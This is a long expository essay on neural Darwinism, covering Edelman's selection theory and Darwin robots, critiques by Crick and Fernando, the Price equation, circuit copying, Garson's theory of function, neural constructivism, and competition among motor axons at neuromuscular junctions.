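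This criticism is less damaging to Edelman's theory than it may seem, because he never claimed that the cortex acquires new functions from nothing. He and Reeke had argued that the changing maps reveal existing connections that normally lose the competition. Some of the original data fit that reading. After Merzenich and colleagues (1984) cut the nerve that serves the palm side of the thumb and first fingers, part of the map immediately showed a crude response to the backs of the same fingers, too soon for new connections to have grown. In another part, neighbouring areas took several days to fill the silent region. The immediate response is good evidence that hidden connections already existed, as the theory requires. But it could have appeared because the usual input had stopped suppressing those connections, without any group of neurons having won a competition.

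In *Response Variance in Functional Maps*, Takahashi, Yokota and Kanzaki (2013) recorded from the auditory cortex of rats and found that neurons' responses varied more in areas that took up more of the map, and that training changed the amount of variation. They suggest that a larger area makes room for a more varied population of neurons, from which the brain can select. This is consistent with Edelman's theory, but following individual groups through training would test it better, because it could show whether the groups that responded best at the start are the ones that gain.

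### Value

A selective process needs some standard of success. In evolution, organisms that leave more descendants become more common, so no separate standard is needed. Neuronal groups leave no descendants, so something else has to determine which changes in their synapses last. Edelman called this standard value. An animal inherits systems that respond to events important to its survival, such as food entering the mouth, and their activity promotes changes in recently active synapses.

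The most likely candidates in a real brain are the neuromodulatory systems, which are small clusters of neurons, many of them in the brainstem, whose axons spread across much of the brain and release chemicals such as dopamine. Barrett, in *Edelman's theory of neural Darwinism*, also mentions opioids. Each axon releases the same chemical over a wide region, so it cannot specify how each synapse changes. The effect on a synapse depends on that synapse's activity at the time.

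Darwin III, one of a series of automata that Edelman's group built, shows how a value system can train eye movements. It was a simulated creature with one movable eye and a jointed arm. Every point in its visual map had connections to the motor cells for all directions of eye movement, so at first the eye wandered at random. Its designers gave it the value "seeing is better than not seeing". If an object appeared on the left and the eye happened to move left, the object landed on the centre of the retina, and the connections that had just been active grew stronger. If the eye moved the wrong way, the active connections tended to weaken. After enough practice the eye jumped to new objects and followed them, though it had trouble with very large ones.

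When the designers removed the value networks, the creature's behaviour no longer converged on anything. Variety and competition were not enough by themselves.

### A robot that learned to avoid bad-tasting blocks

Edelman (2007), in *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices*, described Darwin VII, a later automaton that was a real robot with a simulated brain. It had wheels, a camera, microphones and a gripper, and moved around a black enclosure scattered with metal cubes. Cubes with stripes on top conducted electricity well, which counted as a good taste, while those with white blobs conducted poorly and tasted bad. The two kinds also made different tones. The robot could taste a cube only by picking it up.

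Its brain had about 20,000 units and 450,000 connections. Each unit represented the average activity of about 100 neurons over a fifth of a second. The first visual areas had built-in detectors for blobs, horizontal lines and vertical lines. These areas fed a higher visual area, which fed two sets of motor units, one for approach and one for avoidance. All of these connections could change. At the start they were too weak to trigger any action, and only taste could do so, through fixed connections.

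The supplement to Edelman's article gives the learning rule for the connections that depend on value. In simplified form, the change in a connection's strength at each step is

V × [η × s<sub>pre</sub> × F(s<sub>post</sub>) − ε × (c − c<sub>0</sub>)]

Here s<sub>pre</sub> and s<sub>post</sub> are the activities of the sending and receiving units, c is the connection's present strength, and c<sub>0</sub> is its original strength. The constants η and ε set the speed of learning and of forgetting. F is negative when the receiving unit is only weakly active and positive when its activity passes a threshold, so a connection strengthens when both units are strongly active. V comes from the value area and multiplies the whole change. It is higher for about two seconds after the value area becomes active and peaks at about one second.

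When the robot picked up a blob cube for the first time, the bad taste switched on the avoidance units through the fixed connections and also activated the value area. The visual units that responded to blobs were active too, so their connections to the avoidance units grew stronger. After several such encounters, the sight of blobs was enough to make the robot back away. Because the value area responded to good and bad tastes alike, it marked only that the moment was important, and the built-in reflex determined whether the robot learned to approach or avoid.

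Edelman's team trained seven versions of Darwin VII, with the same body and general anatomy but different random wiring. After ten encounters with each kind of cube, they responded correctly more than 90% of the time. Their activity patterns differed because each had its own wiring and history. This is a small demonstration of how different brains can arrive at the same behaviour.

The robot experiment is a weak test of whether selection among groups explains the learning. Each unit already represented about 100 neurons, so the designers had assumed groups from the start. They also chose visual detectors that suited the patterns on the cubes, so the robot's world was not entirely unlabelled. A better test would check whether robots with more varied initial wiring learned better than those with less. Reeke and Edelman said their earlier models could show that the theory was consistent but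 could not provide evidence that real brains work this way.

### A standard from outside the groups

The groups in these automata compete, but the value system strongly influences which ones win. The process is therefore more like cattle breeding than natural selection in the wild. A cow that eats the most and gives the least milk might do well in a wild herd, but a farmer would not breed from her. Similarly, a group that fires often but never helps to bring about anything the animal values should gain less than one that does. If Edelman is right, value systems give brains some protection against self-serving parts.

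Selection can work without a value system by favouring groups that match frequent patterns. Stepanik (2023), in *Unsupervised learning architecture based on neural Darwinism and Hopfield networks recognizes symbols*, built a model with nearly 50,000 groups of 16 neurons, each with random connections. When a letter appears, the groups that match it best pass part of their connection strengths to their neighbours, which is closer to reproduction than anything in Edelman's theory. Over time, groups tuned to the letters became common, and a second layer learned almost the whole alphabet. Selecting by frequency works for an alphabet, but an animal that learned only this way would pay more attention to leaves than to snakes, because it sees leaves more often.

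Value also gives incomplete protection, because an inherited value is only a rough guide to what is good for an animal. An animal that values light on the centre of its retina could satisfy that value by staring at a lamp while a predator crept up behind it. The groups of neurons that kept its eye on the lamp would grow stronger, even though they put the animal in danger.

Value controls only some synapses. Darwin X, a robot with a simulated hippocampus, learned to find a hidden platform, and its median search time fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 in the last four. Value affected the connections from the hippocampus to the steering units and to the value area itself. The connections within the hippocampus changed according to local activity alone, so a group of neurons there could gain strength whether or not it helped the robot find the platform.

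The groups can even influence the standard by which they are selected. In Darwin VII, the connections from the higher visual area to the value area could change, so the sight of a cube could come to activate the value area before the robot had tasted anything. This is useful because it lets an animal learn from signs of food as well as from food. But a group could also learn to excite the value area, and so increase the changes in its own synapses, even when nothing good had happened. Edelman does not report that any of the robots developed this problem.

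Darwin X had a learning rule that would limit how much a group of neurons could gain by exciting the value area. Except when the robot was on the platform or touching a wall, its value-dependent connections changed according to S(t) − S(t − τ), the value area's current activity minus its activity a short time earlier. If a group kept the value area constantly excited, this difference would be zero and the group would gain nothing.

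## The objection that selection in the brain is not Darwinian

In natural selection, successful organisms leave offspring that resemble them. Neuronal groups leave no offspring, and synapses do so only in a loose sense, so several critics have denied that theories like Edelman's and Changeux's are Darwinian. Part of this dispute is only about terminology, but the presence or absence of copying also affects what kinds of self-serving parts a brain could contain. Parasites, which are among the most elaborate self-serving things in nature, took many generations of copying to evolve. A process without copying might keep a part that happens to serve itself but have no good way of improving it.

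### Crick, Michod and Edelman

Francis Crick, who discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson and later turned to neuroscience, reviewed Edelman's book in 1989. According to The Scientist's *University Briefs*, he also told an audience in San Diego that the book had good ideas but that Edelman's claims for it were misleading.

Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012) quote the main points of Crick's review in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*. Crick accepted that synapses can be selected, since a synapse that grows stronger is comparable to an immune cell that multiplies. But he argued that synapses grow stronger or weaker in nearly every theory of neural networks, so a "theory of synaptic selection" would describe almost all of them and tell us little about brains in particular.

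Crick did not accept that groups are selected. Selection requires existing candidates, but Edelman's simulation of the hand map began with a confused mass of connections and hardly any groups. Crick thought the simulation demonstrated selection of synapses and suggested calling the rest "group formation".

The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod read the same book and found the analogy with natural selection convincing. Organisms differ in how well they suit their environment, which affects how many offspring they leave, and so some genotypes become more common. Similarly, differences in neuronal groups' connections affect how well they respond to a stimulus, and so some groups become more likely to respond next time. In his analogy, the probability of responding takes the place of reproductive success. Crick's objection was that the two are too different to be worth comparing.

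Edelman replied in 1993 that his critics had misunderstood selection. He agreed that natural selection works through differences in reproduction, whereas selection by experience works through "differential amplification" of populations of synapses. Since the brain keeps producing variation and selecting from it, he considered the metaphor of neural Darwinism "not inappropriate". This is a modest defence, because he concedes that nothing reproduces. In Web of Stories' *Response to criticism of Neural Darwinism*, recorded in 2005, he discussed how dense the book was and how his institute had modelled reentry. He also admitted that the theory did not give him the sense of completion that his work on antibodies had, but he did not return to the question of reproduction.

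### What the Price equation measures

Fernando and his co-authors think that Crick and Michod were using different concepts of selection. The broader concept comes from George Price, who published a general equation for selection in 1970:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is some trait of each member of a population, and w is the member's fitness, meaning how much its share grows or shrinks. A bar marks an average and Δ marks a change. The first term on the right, the covariance, is positive when members with higher values of the trait tend to have higher fitness. The second is the average change within members, weighted by fitness. In biology w is usually the number of offspring, but the equation also works if w is something else.

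Suppose three neuronal groups have equal influence and respond to a stimulus with strengths of 2, 4 and 6, so the average response is 4. Experience then multiplies their influence by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which average 1. Multiplying each response by its multiplier gives 1, 4 and 9, which average about 4.67. The covariance between response and multiplier is this figure minus the product of the two original averages, 4 × 1, or about 0.67. The average response, weighted by influence, therefore rises from 4 to about 4.67. No group has copied anything, but the group with the strongest response now has half of the total influence instead of a third.

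The second term was zero because no group's own response changed. Now suppose that changes in the groups' synapses also raise each group's response by 3. The second term is then 3, and the average rises by 3.67 instead of 0.67. More than four fifths of this improvement comes from changes within the groups. Instruction belongs in this term because it alters members instead of selecting among them.

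Fernando and colleagues use this division to restate Crick's complaint about the hand map. If the groups change drastically while they are supposedly competing, selection among them may explain little of the result. Fernando and colleagues reply that selection can still act on the groups once the groups have settled. Measuring both terms of the equation throughout a simulation could help to resolve this disagreement, but as of 2012 nobody had done so for synapses and groups.

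Edelman's theory involves selection in Price's sense, as Fernando and his co-authors conclude, but so do many other processes. Price told a friend that his equation also applied to choosing a radio station by turning a dial.

### What the equation leaves out

The Price equation describes how an average changes in one step, but it does not specify what will happen in the next. Three identical groups that each respond with a strength of 4.67 have the same average as the three groups above, but selection could not change their average, because the groups do not differ. To predict the next average, one has to know how much influence each group has and what will happen to it. The equation also does not explain where new variants come from. If the three responses stay fixed at 2, 4 and 6, strengthening can bring the average close to 6 but never above it.

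The British biologist John Maynard Smith defined units of evolution as entities that multiply, pass on their properties and vary. Multiplication means that one entity makes two, two make four, and so on. A mule is alive but does not multiply, so it is not a unit of evolution. A fire multiplies but does not pass on its properties, since how it burns depends on its fuel and the wind rather than on the match that lit it. Natural selection can act on entities that meet all three conditions if some of the properties they pass on affect how well they survive or multiply.

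Neuronal groups vary but do not multiply, so Fernando and his co-authors conclude that "neural Darwinism" is the wrong name for Edelman's theory. They say much the same of Changeux's original theory, because its single round of pruning allows no further generations. One could still use the word "Darwinian" more loosely, as Edelman did. It matters more whether a brain without units of evolution would be worse at finding solutions.

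### What copying adds to a search

A protein 100 amino acids long can have any of about 10<sup>130</sup> sequences, far more than anyone could make and test. Selection from a ready-made collection works badly when there are so many possibilities. With RNA, a relative of DNA, a chemist might need at least 10 billion random strands for an even chance of finding one that does a particular simple job. In simulations, a population of 10,000 strands typically reaches its target after about 100 generations of mutation and selection, or roughly a million strands in all. The jobs differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but it illustrates how copying with small variations helps by concentrating the search around strands that already work fairly well.

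Fernando and his co-authors explain the difference by imagining robots that search for the highest point in a range of hills. A single robot that only walks uphill may get stuck on a low hill. A team does better if the higher robots get more of the fuel, but those on low hills remain stranded. If the higher robots can also call the others to join them, the whole team can search the best area found so far. Calling the others corresponds to copying. In the theories of Edelman and Changeux, successful parts gain resources but do not pass their arrangement on to the rest.

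The test of this used a control network for a robot that had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle in very variable lighting. The search could change both the network and the choice of camera pixels that fed into it. Each method got 8 million trials in a simulation, and the highest possible score was 1.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random networks, without any search | 0.02 |
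| Hill-climbing from many random starting points | 0.13 |
| A population that competes for trials, without copying | 0.38 |
| The same population with copying | 1.00 |

The last two methods differed only in copying, so the experiment is good evidence that copying helped on this task, though it does not show that copying always helps. The authors chose a problem with noisy scores and a few good solutions that lie far apart, and they say that simple hill-climbing can do as well on smoother problems. In 1994 other researchers had found, to general surprise, that a hill-climber could beat an evolutionary method on a standard test problem.

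The experiment also left out gradient descent, which can train very large networks without copying because it calculates which way to change each weight. Copying is most useful when a search method can only try a change and measure the result. How much a brain would gain from copying therefore depends on how much information each synapse receives about its contribution to an error.

Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry (2008) point out in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* that copying also protects solutions that already work. If a group of neurons changes for the worse and cannot change back, the brain loses what the group used to do. With a copy, the brain can experiment on one version and keep the other. Van Belle made the stronger claim in 1997 that without replication neural Darwinism amounts to random search. Fernando and colleagues reject this because random changes can lead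 to steady improvement if reward makes the better ones more likely to last, as in Sebastian Seung's model of a reward-seeking synapse.

### Do synapses reproduce?

In *Hebb and Darwin* (1998), the neuroscientist Paul Adams argued that the brain already has units of evolution, its synapses, and called this "synaptic Darwinism". A synapse releases its chemical in packets, so it can grow stronger in steps. Adams counts an increase from one packet to two as replication, and weakening as death. A mutation occurs when the strengthening goes slightly astray and the axon makes a contact with a neighbouring cell instead of strengthening its contact with the original one. Reward signals sent to a whole layer of neurons then favour some of these patterns of connection.

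The first part of this analogy is weak. When a gene replicates, the two copies usually separate, and one can survive without the other. A synapse that doubles in strength still joins the same two neurons in the same place, so it has grown rather than reproduced. Mutation in Adams's sense is closer to reproduction, because it creates a second contact with its own chance of surviving. The new contact also inherits something, since it carries signals from the same axon. To establish that synapses evolve this way, researchers would need to show that strong synapses produce more new contacts nearby than weak ones do. If new contacts appear equally often everywhere, strong synapses have no more offspring than weak ones.

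A mathematical result seems to support Adams. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen published an equation for a population of molecules that copy themselves with occasional errors. In compact form, it is

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = Σ<sub>j</sub> m<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>G

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the amount of molecule type i, and m<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which molecules of type j produce type i. This production is accurate copying when i and j are the same and mutation when they differ. G is the total rate of production divided by the total amount of molecules, and subtracting x<sub>i</sub>G keeps the total amount constant.

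Fernando and Szathmáry showed in 2010 that Oja's rule, a version of Hebb's rule that prevents synapses from growing without limit, has almost the same form. The strengths of a neuron's synapses take the place of the amounts of each molecule. If two inputs are often active together, activity in one helps to strengthen the other's synapse, much as one type of molecule adds to another by mutating into it. But to match Oja's rule, mutation has to be about as common as accurate copying, whereas in real molecules it is usually rarer by orders of magnitude.

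This does not show that synapses reproduce. Eigen's equation describes how amounts change, and an amount can rise because things multiply or because they grow. A computer can solve the equation without anything replicating inside it. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in light of evidence, has the same form as a standard equation for natural selection, but hypotheses do not reproduce. Fernando and his co-authors make the same point about their own result.

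### Repeated rounds of growth and loss

Another way to make Changeux's theory more Darwinian is to have the growth and pruning of synapses repeat. Adult brains continue to form and lose synapses, and *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* (de Vladar and Szathmáry, 2015) describes Michael Kilgard's proposal for how this could support learning. He proposed that each time an animal faces a new task, the relevant part of its cortex grows extra synapses, keeps the useful ones and eliminates the rest. This would answer the objection that pruning happens only once, but Kilgard did not specify exactly what varies or describe the process quantitatively.

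Repeated selection can accumulate improvements without copying. Suppose a circuit has room for 100 synapses, and each new synapse has a one in ten chance of being useful. In every round, the circuit keeps the useful synapses and replaces the others at random. It has about 10 useful synapses after one round and about 88 after twenty, although none of them has been copied.

But this example assumes that the brain can evaluate each synapse separately. Suppose that five synapses are useful only if all five are right. The chance of getting all of them right at once is 1 in 100,000, and a correct synapse in an incomplete set is no more useful than a wrong one, so the brain has no basis for keeping it. Copying would not help the brain find the first complete set either, unless partly correct sets were of some use. Once the brain had a complete set, though, it could test changes on a copy without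 risking the original. This would require copying whole circuits, not single synapses.

### Models in which circuits are copied

In 2008, Fernando and colleagues proposed a model of how neurons could copy a pattern of connections. The model has a "parent" layer, which contains the wiring to be copied, and an "offspring" layer, whose neurons start with weak, random connections to one another. Each parent neuron has a strong connection to one partner in the offspring layer.

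The simulation activates parent neurons at random, about five times a second. If parent neuron 1 makes parent neuron 2 fire, their partners in the offspring layer tend to fire in the same order. Because a synapse strengthens when its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron, a connection gradually forms from partner 1 to partner 2. After 1,000 simulated seconds, the offspring layer had copied the connections in a row of 50 neurons without a mistake.

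The method had trouble with more complicated wiring. If neuron 1 activates neuron 2, which activates neuron 3, then neuron 1 also regularly fires before neuron 3, so the copy can gain a direct connection from 1 to 3 that the parent lacks. The team reduced these errors by adding neurons that detect and correct them, and by limiting how far activity could spread. With these additions, the method could evolve networks of 20 to 30 neurons towards a chosen pattern of wiring. A later version did not need the correcting neurons. These circuits are still far smaller than the groups in Edelman's theory.

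Another possibility is that the brain copies patterns of activity instead of wiring. In *Islands in the Mind* (1991), the neurophysiologist William Calvin argued that a Darwinian process requires more than survival of the fittest, because it depends on how successfully patterns get copied. He proposed that certain cells in the cortex each excite a ring of cells about half a millimetre away. Where the rings of two cells with the same firing pattern overlap, another cell would receive both signals and take up the pattern, which could spread across the cortex in a grid of hexagons. But in 2012 Fernando and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence for the ring of activation the idea requires around each cell. Two years earlier, Fernando, Szathmáry and another co-author had published a simulation that copies activity more simply, using neurons that can stay on or off and inhibitory neurons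 that control when copying happens.

This line of research is called Darwinian neurodynamics. In their 2015 model, de Vladar and Szathmáry gave a very large number of circuits the same problem and let the most successful ones overwrite the least successful. The circuits also learned by Oja's rule. This combination found solutions faster than mutation and selection alone, because the learned connections began to steer new variants towards improvements. Genetic mutations usually have no such guidance, so evolution inside a brain could in principle be more efficient than evolution among organisms. But de Vladar and Szathmáry treated the copying as a "black box" and left a realistic mechanism for later work, so their model is evidence of how useful copying would be if brains could do it.

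### Has anyone seen a brain copy a circuit?

In 2012 Fernando and his co-authors wrote that they did not know whether the brain has units of evolution, and they called the evidence circumstantial. One neuron can acquire another's pattern of responses, which they consider the simplest case of copying. Experimenters have also changed the connections in networks of cultured neurons by stimulating them in patterns, and another experiment found that the firing patterns of place cells can produce lasting changes in synapses. None of these findings shows one circuit copying its wiring into another, which then passes it on with variations. In 2015 de Vladar and Szathmáry still said that experiments would have to decide the matter, so the copying of circuits was then a hypothesis supported by simulations.

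To test the hypothesis, researchers could train one small circuit and see whether an untrained neighbour acquires the same wiring. They would need to look for shared details that the task does not require, since two circuits can become similar by solving the same problem. If Changeux's variability theorem is right, two independent circuits are unlikely to share all their incidental details.

If circuits can copy themselves, self-serving parts become more plausible. In the simulations, the programmers decide which circuits to copy according to how well they solve a problem. In a brain, copying might depend partly on something else, such as how strongly a circuit fires. A circuit that was good at copying its wiring onto others could then spread even if it was useless to the animal, and variants that were better at spreading could replace it. Without copying, a circuit can still outlast its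 rivals at the animal's expense, as in the earlier example of circuits that silence their neighbours. It can get better at this if its own synapses keep changing, but it cannot spread its improvements to other circuits.

### Can a synapse have a function of its own?

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Many philosophers explain the difference by history, saying that hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, whereas the noise did not. This "selected effects" theory has trouble with the brain area that recognises written words, because writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced an area for reading.

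The philosopher Justin Garson proposes to solve this by counting selection within a single lifetime. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its "differential reproduction or its differential retention" within a biological population. A synapse can therefore have a function without leaving offspring, if the brain kept it rather than another synapse because of something it did. Garson defended the theory again in *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016).

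The word "differential" excludes things that perpetuate themselves without outlasting a competitor. If a laboratory hose leaks poisonous gas that knocks out anyone who comes to fix it, the leak lasts because it knocks people out, but knocking people out is not its function. Many synapses also perpetuate themselves, and if this were enough for a function, the neurons that produce an epileptic seizure might have the function of producing seizures.

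Garson also uses this requirement to answer Crick's claim that almost every theory can be described as synaptic selection. Suppose that one synapse strengthens because its two neurons often fire together, while another weakens because its neurons do not. If neither affects the other's chance of survival, Garson does not count this as selection, because the two synapses do not belong to the same population. Selection requires members that affect one another's survival, usually by competing.

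There is good evidence that some synapses affect one another in this way. Hubel and Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for the first few months of life. Most cells in the visual cortex then responded only to the other eye. Lack of use alone does not explain this, because kittens raised in complete darkness, who used neither eye, kept largely normal responses to both. The activity of the open eye must therefore have contributed to the loss of connections from the closed one. Garson regards selection of synapses as well documented, but he knows of no such case for neuronal groups. His argument therefore supports Changeux's theory more than Edelman's.

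If Garson is right, a synapse's function need not be useful to the animal. In the earlier example of three axons competing for a muscle fibre, the function of A's ending would be what it did that kept it in place, such as building up the stabilising factor, even though B would have served the animal just as well.

Garson suggests that drug addiction may involve a harmful function of this kind. Addictive drugs release dopamine, which may strengthen the synapses that lead to drug-taking. If those synapses outcompete others because they cause dopamine release, then causing it is their function, even though it ruins the person's health. He offers this only as a possibility, because researchers do not know whether strengthening these synapses weakens others. A part with a function in Garson's sense would have the history of selection that a self-serving part needs, but showing that it does harm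 would take separate evidence.

In *Function, persistence, and selection*, the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat (2021) agrees that things can have functions without reproducing, but objects to how Garson limits which things have them. Bourrat considers a beach where waves wear down the soft rocks first, so the hard ones last longer. It seems odd to say that hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson avoids this conclusion by denying that the rocks form a population, since they do not affect one another's survival. He also denies that a pile of rocks knocking together in the waves forms a population, because each rock touches only a few others.

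Bourrat raises two strong objections to Garson's requirement that members of a population interact. The first uses pebbles small enough for every wave to lift and mix. Each pebble collides with many others over time, so they meet Garson's standard for a population, but giving them functions seems just as odd. This suggests that the requirement lets in cases Garson wants to exclude. The second objection is that biologists often describe selection without any interaction. Two strains of bacteria may grow in a broth with more food than either can use, and the faster-growing strain still becomes more common, which suggests that the requirement also excludes real cases of selection.

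Bourrat accepts that the rocks have a function, but only a very weak one. Selection among things that persist without reproducing can favour the hardest rock already on the beach, but it cannot gradually build anything as complex as an eye. He suggests that functions come in degrees, which one might measure with the Price equation. A synapse that the brain has kept would then have a real function, though usually a much weaker one than a heart has.

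This weakens Garson's answer to Crick. If selection does not require members to affect one another, almost any network in which some synapses last longer than others involves selection, as Crick complained. Bourrat could reply that the useful question is how much selection there is. But the Price equation would not always give the ranking he expects. In the example of the three groups, the covariance is 0.67 whether the best group grows stronger or leaves more offspring. The advantage of reproduction appears only over many rounds, as new variants build on earlier ones. Synapses may also have more of this advantage than rocks do, because a brain keeps growing new synapses to replace those it loses, whereas waves only wear the rocks away.

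## The objection that brains are built by growth and teaching

Crick and Fernando agreed that brains involve some selection but disputed whether that makes them Darwinian. Other critics doubted that selection plays a large role. In *Is neural development Darwinian?* (1996), Dale Purves, Leonard White and David Riddle argued that activity builds circuits mainly by guiding their growth, rather than by eliminating excess connections. Raevsky, Alexandrov and colleagues trace the idea of selection in neural development to the German anatomist Wilhelm Roux, who proposed in the 1880s that growing nerve branches struggle with one another for space and nutrition.

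Quartz and Sejnowski (1997), in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, argued at greater length for the same view, which they called neural constructivism. They argued that signals from the world cause axons and dendrites to grow in particular places, so a child's circuits become more complex as the child learns. If they are right, much of brain development is closer to instruction than to selection, because the signals affect what the brain grows as well as which existing connections it keeps.

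### Evidence for growth

In the visual cortex of a newborn kitten, axons carrying signals from the two eyes overlap. They later separate into alternating stripes, and the usual explanation was that each axon loses the branches that lie in the wrong stripe. Antonini and Stryker traced individual axons and found that many more branches grew than disappeared. In the first week of separation, the typical number of branch points on an axon rose from about 35 to 96, and its total length from 7.5 to 12.8 millimetres.

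Friedlander and colleagues found something similar in cats that grew up with one eye closed. In one class of axons, those from the closed eye had failed to grow rather than shrunk, while those from the open eye had grown faster and further than usual. So a covered eye may lose its influence over the cortex partly because some of its connections never formed. But the axons could still have been competing, since the open eye's axons may have taken space that the others would have used. The result is therefore stronger evidence against pruning than against competition.

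Quartz and Sejnowski rely most on evidence about dendrites. On a typical neuron in the human frontal cortex, one set of dendrites has a total length of about 0.2 millimetres at birth, 2 at six months, 3 at two years and nearly 7 in an adult. With this much growth, the number of synapses could increase even if they became sparser along the dendrites. However, these lengths come from a 1961 study. In a later study by Petanjek and colleagues, the dendrites had roughly finished growing much earlier, by about age three.

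Pruning also seemed to happen too late to explain how young animals learn. In the prefrontal cortex of macaques, synaptic density peaked at about two months and did not begin to fall until puberty. Huttenlocher's human data could not settle the matter because his sample included no children between 1 and 5 or between 8 and 15. Petanjek and colleagues filled some of this gap, and their results partly support both sides. Spine density was still rising while children learned to walk and talk, as Quartz and Sejnowski would expect. But it then declined over many years, so people also lose many synapses while they are still learning.

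Activity also seems to affect where dendrites grow. Neurons in the mouse visual cortex normally extend some dendrites into the layer where signals from the eyes arrive, but in mice without eyes, these dendrites grew away from that layer. When experimenters removed the eyes of newborn hamsters, neurons in a visual area of the midbrain grew towards fibres that carry signals about touch, and most of them came to respond to touch. Learning can add synapses in adults too. Rats that learned difficult movements had 25% more synapses on each Purkinje cell, while rats that only exercised gained blood vessels but no significant number of synapses.

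Quartz and Sejnowski thought growth would also make a brain a better learner. A small network cannot represent a complicated task, but a large one has so many possible settings that it may need a huge number of examples to find a good one. A network that starts small and adds structure only as needed could avoid both problems. They cited mathematical results showing that, for some problems, finding the right weights is computationally intractable in a network of fixed size but feasible in one that can add units as it learns.

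The link to brains is weak. Terry Elliott and Nigel Shadbolt pointed out in a published reply that adding a unit to a network is like adding a neuron, and the cortex is not adding neurons during the period in question. Quartz and Sejnowski would need to show that growing a dendrite is as powerful as adding a unit. They argued that each stretch of dendrite may process signals separately, which would make it something like a unit, but they did not prove it. Engineers have since had great success training very large networks of fixed size, so a powerful learner evidently does not have to grow.

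### Whether growth is blind

Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and Stanislas Dehaene defended selection in a commentary published alongside Quartz and Sejnowski's paper. They objected that nobody believes in one burst of growth followed by one round of pruning. Changeux had already written that synapses form in successive waves, each with its own surplus and its own selection. If a neuron grows 300 provisional synapses a month and loses 200 of them, it still gains 100 a month. The total can therefore rise even while selection eliminates most of the new synapses.

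They gave a similar explanation for growth that appears to have a direction. If branches sprout in random directions and only those that meet a suitable partner survive, the finished neuron will look as though it had grown towards its partners. The immune system also seems to respond intelligently to each new antigen, and its response is produced by selection.

The behavioural evidence came from infants. At 8 to 10 months, babies can still distinguish speech sounds that their own language does not use, but by 10 to 12 months they have lost this ability. The loss depends on experience, as selection predicts. But it is not good evidence that synapses have disappeared, because weakening or rearranging them could have the same effect.

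James Black and William Greenough took a position in between. They thought the brain produces surplus synapses and prunes them for experiences that every member of a species can expect, such as seeing patterned light, but builds new synapses for experiences particular to an individual, such as learning where its food is. They added that even these new synapses might arise through a small local surplus followed by selection, which no data then available ruled out.

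This reply makes selection difficult to refute, since one can redescribe almost any growth as rapid sprouting and loss. A fair test would look at where new connections first appear. If growth is blind, activity should affect which connections last but not where they form. The experiment by Subramanian, Nedivi and colleagues comes close to this test, because light affected which new spines lasted but not how many appeared. The result favours selection for spines, although light might still have changed where they appeared. It also does not show how whole branches grow in infancy.

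Growth and selection may well work together. Hurford, Joseph and colleagues (1997), in *Evolution might select constructivism*, suggested that growth could supply the material for selection to work on. If so, the important question is how much of the final wiring each explains, which could differ between brain regions.

### Removing one competitor

A surplus followed by a loss does not show that the parts competed. Robinson (2012), in *Axons Compete for Neuromuscular Junctions*, lists three possible reasons why a muscle fibre ends up with one axon. The extra axons might withdraw at random, the neuron and muscle might determine in advance which one stays, or the axons might compete. Earlier experiments had given indirect evidence for competition. When experimenters cut most of the motor axons to a young muscle, the remaining axons kept far more of their connections than usual, as Callaway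 (1988) notes in *Regulation of Competitive Interactions During Neuromuscular Synapse Elimination*.

Turney and Lichtman tested this directly in *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo* (2012). They chose junctions with two axons in week-old mice, destroyed one axon with a laser, and usually looked again a day later. The procedure worked at 15 junctions. At 14 of them, they had destroyed the axon that looked stronger, and the remaining axon covered only 12% of the junction on average.

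In normal development, the smaller axon is about twice as likely to withdraw as the larger one. In the experiment, all 14 remaining axons stayed. If each had had a one in three chance of staying, this would happen only about once in 4.8 million such experiments. Most of the axons had spread over the whole junction within a day, including two that had started with just 1% of it.

At another 18 junctions, Turney and Lichtman destroyed the winning axon after its rival had withdrawn, and ten of the rivals grew back. The losing axons were evidently not defective, and their withdrawal could be reversed. This is strong evidence that an axon withdraws because the other axon is present.

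It is less clear whether the winning axon pushes its rival out or moves in after the rival has left. Once in hundreds of attempts, Turney and Lichtman saw an axon withdraw and leave part of the junction bare, and by the next day the other axon had filled the gap. In adult mice, they destroyed small nerve endings covering 5% to 30% of a junction, and regrowth followed at 12 of 22 junctions, even though the rest of the junction still had its nerve supply. Empty sites therefore seem to attract growth. Turney and Lichtman think withdrawal generally comes first, though they have directly observed this only once in normal development.

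They also built a computer model in which axons compete but none is better than the others. At the start, the sites of a junction are divided at random among six axons. At each step, one randomly chosen site loses its axon, and the axon at a randomly chosen neighbouring site takes it over. After about 1,000 steps, a single axon held every site. In the run they illustrate, the axon that started with the fewest sites won.

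Biologists call this kind of process drift. In a model like this one, an axon's chance of winning is roughly its share of the sites at the start, so an axon with two thirds of the junction should win about twice as often as its rival. Larger axons have a similar advantage in real muscles, so their tendency to win is not evidence that they are better in any other way. To show selection for something like activity or strength, an experimenter has to change that property and see whether the result changes.

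### Whether the more active axon wins

In *Genetic evidence that relative synaptic efficacy biases the outcome of synaptic competition*, Buffelli, Burgess and colleagues (2003) genetically impaired transmission from one of two axons on the same muscle fibre in mice. They targeted an enzyme that makes acetylcholine, the chemical that motor axons release onto muscle. The axon that excited the muscle more strongly was much more likely to win the competition.

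*Tumor necrosis factor alpha mediates neuromuscular synapse elimination* describes an experiment on cultured cells that supports the same conclusion. Two motor neurons shared a muscle cell, and only one of them responded to light. When flashes of blue light made that neuron fire, the other neuron's axon gradually withdrew.

But Callaway, Soha and Van Essen (1987), in *Competition favouring inactive over active motor neurons during synapse elimination*, had found the opposite. They worked on the soleus, a calf muscle, in newborn rabbits, and blocked all activity in a small fraction of its motor neurons for four days. They then measured how much force each neuron could produce, which indicates how many muscle fibres it had kept. The silent neurons had kept more fibres than the active ones.

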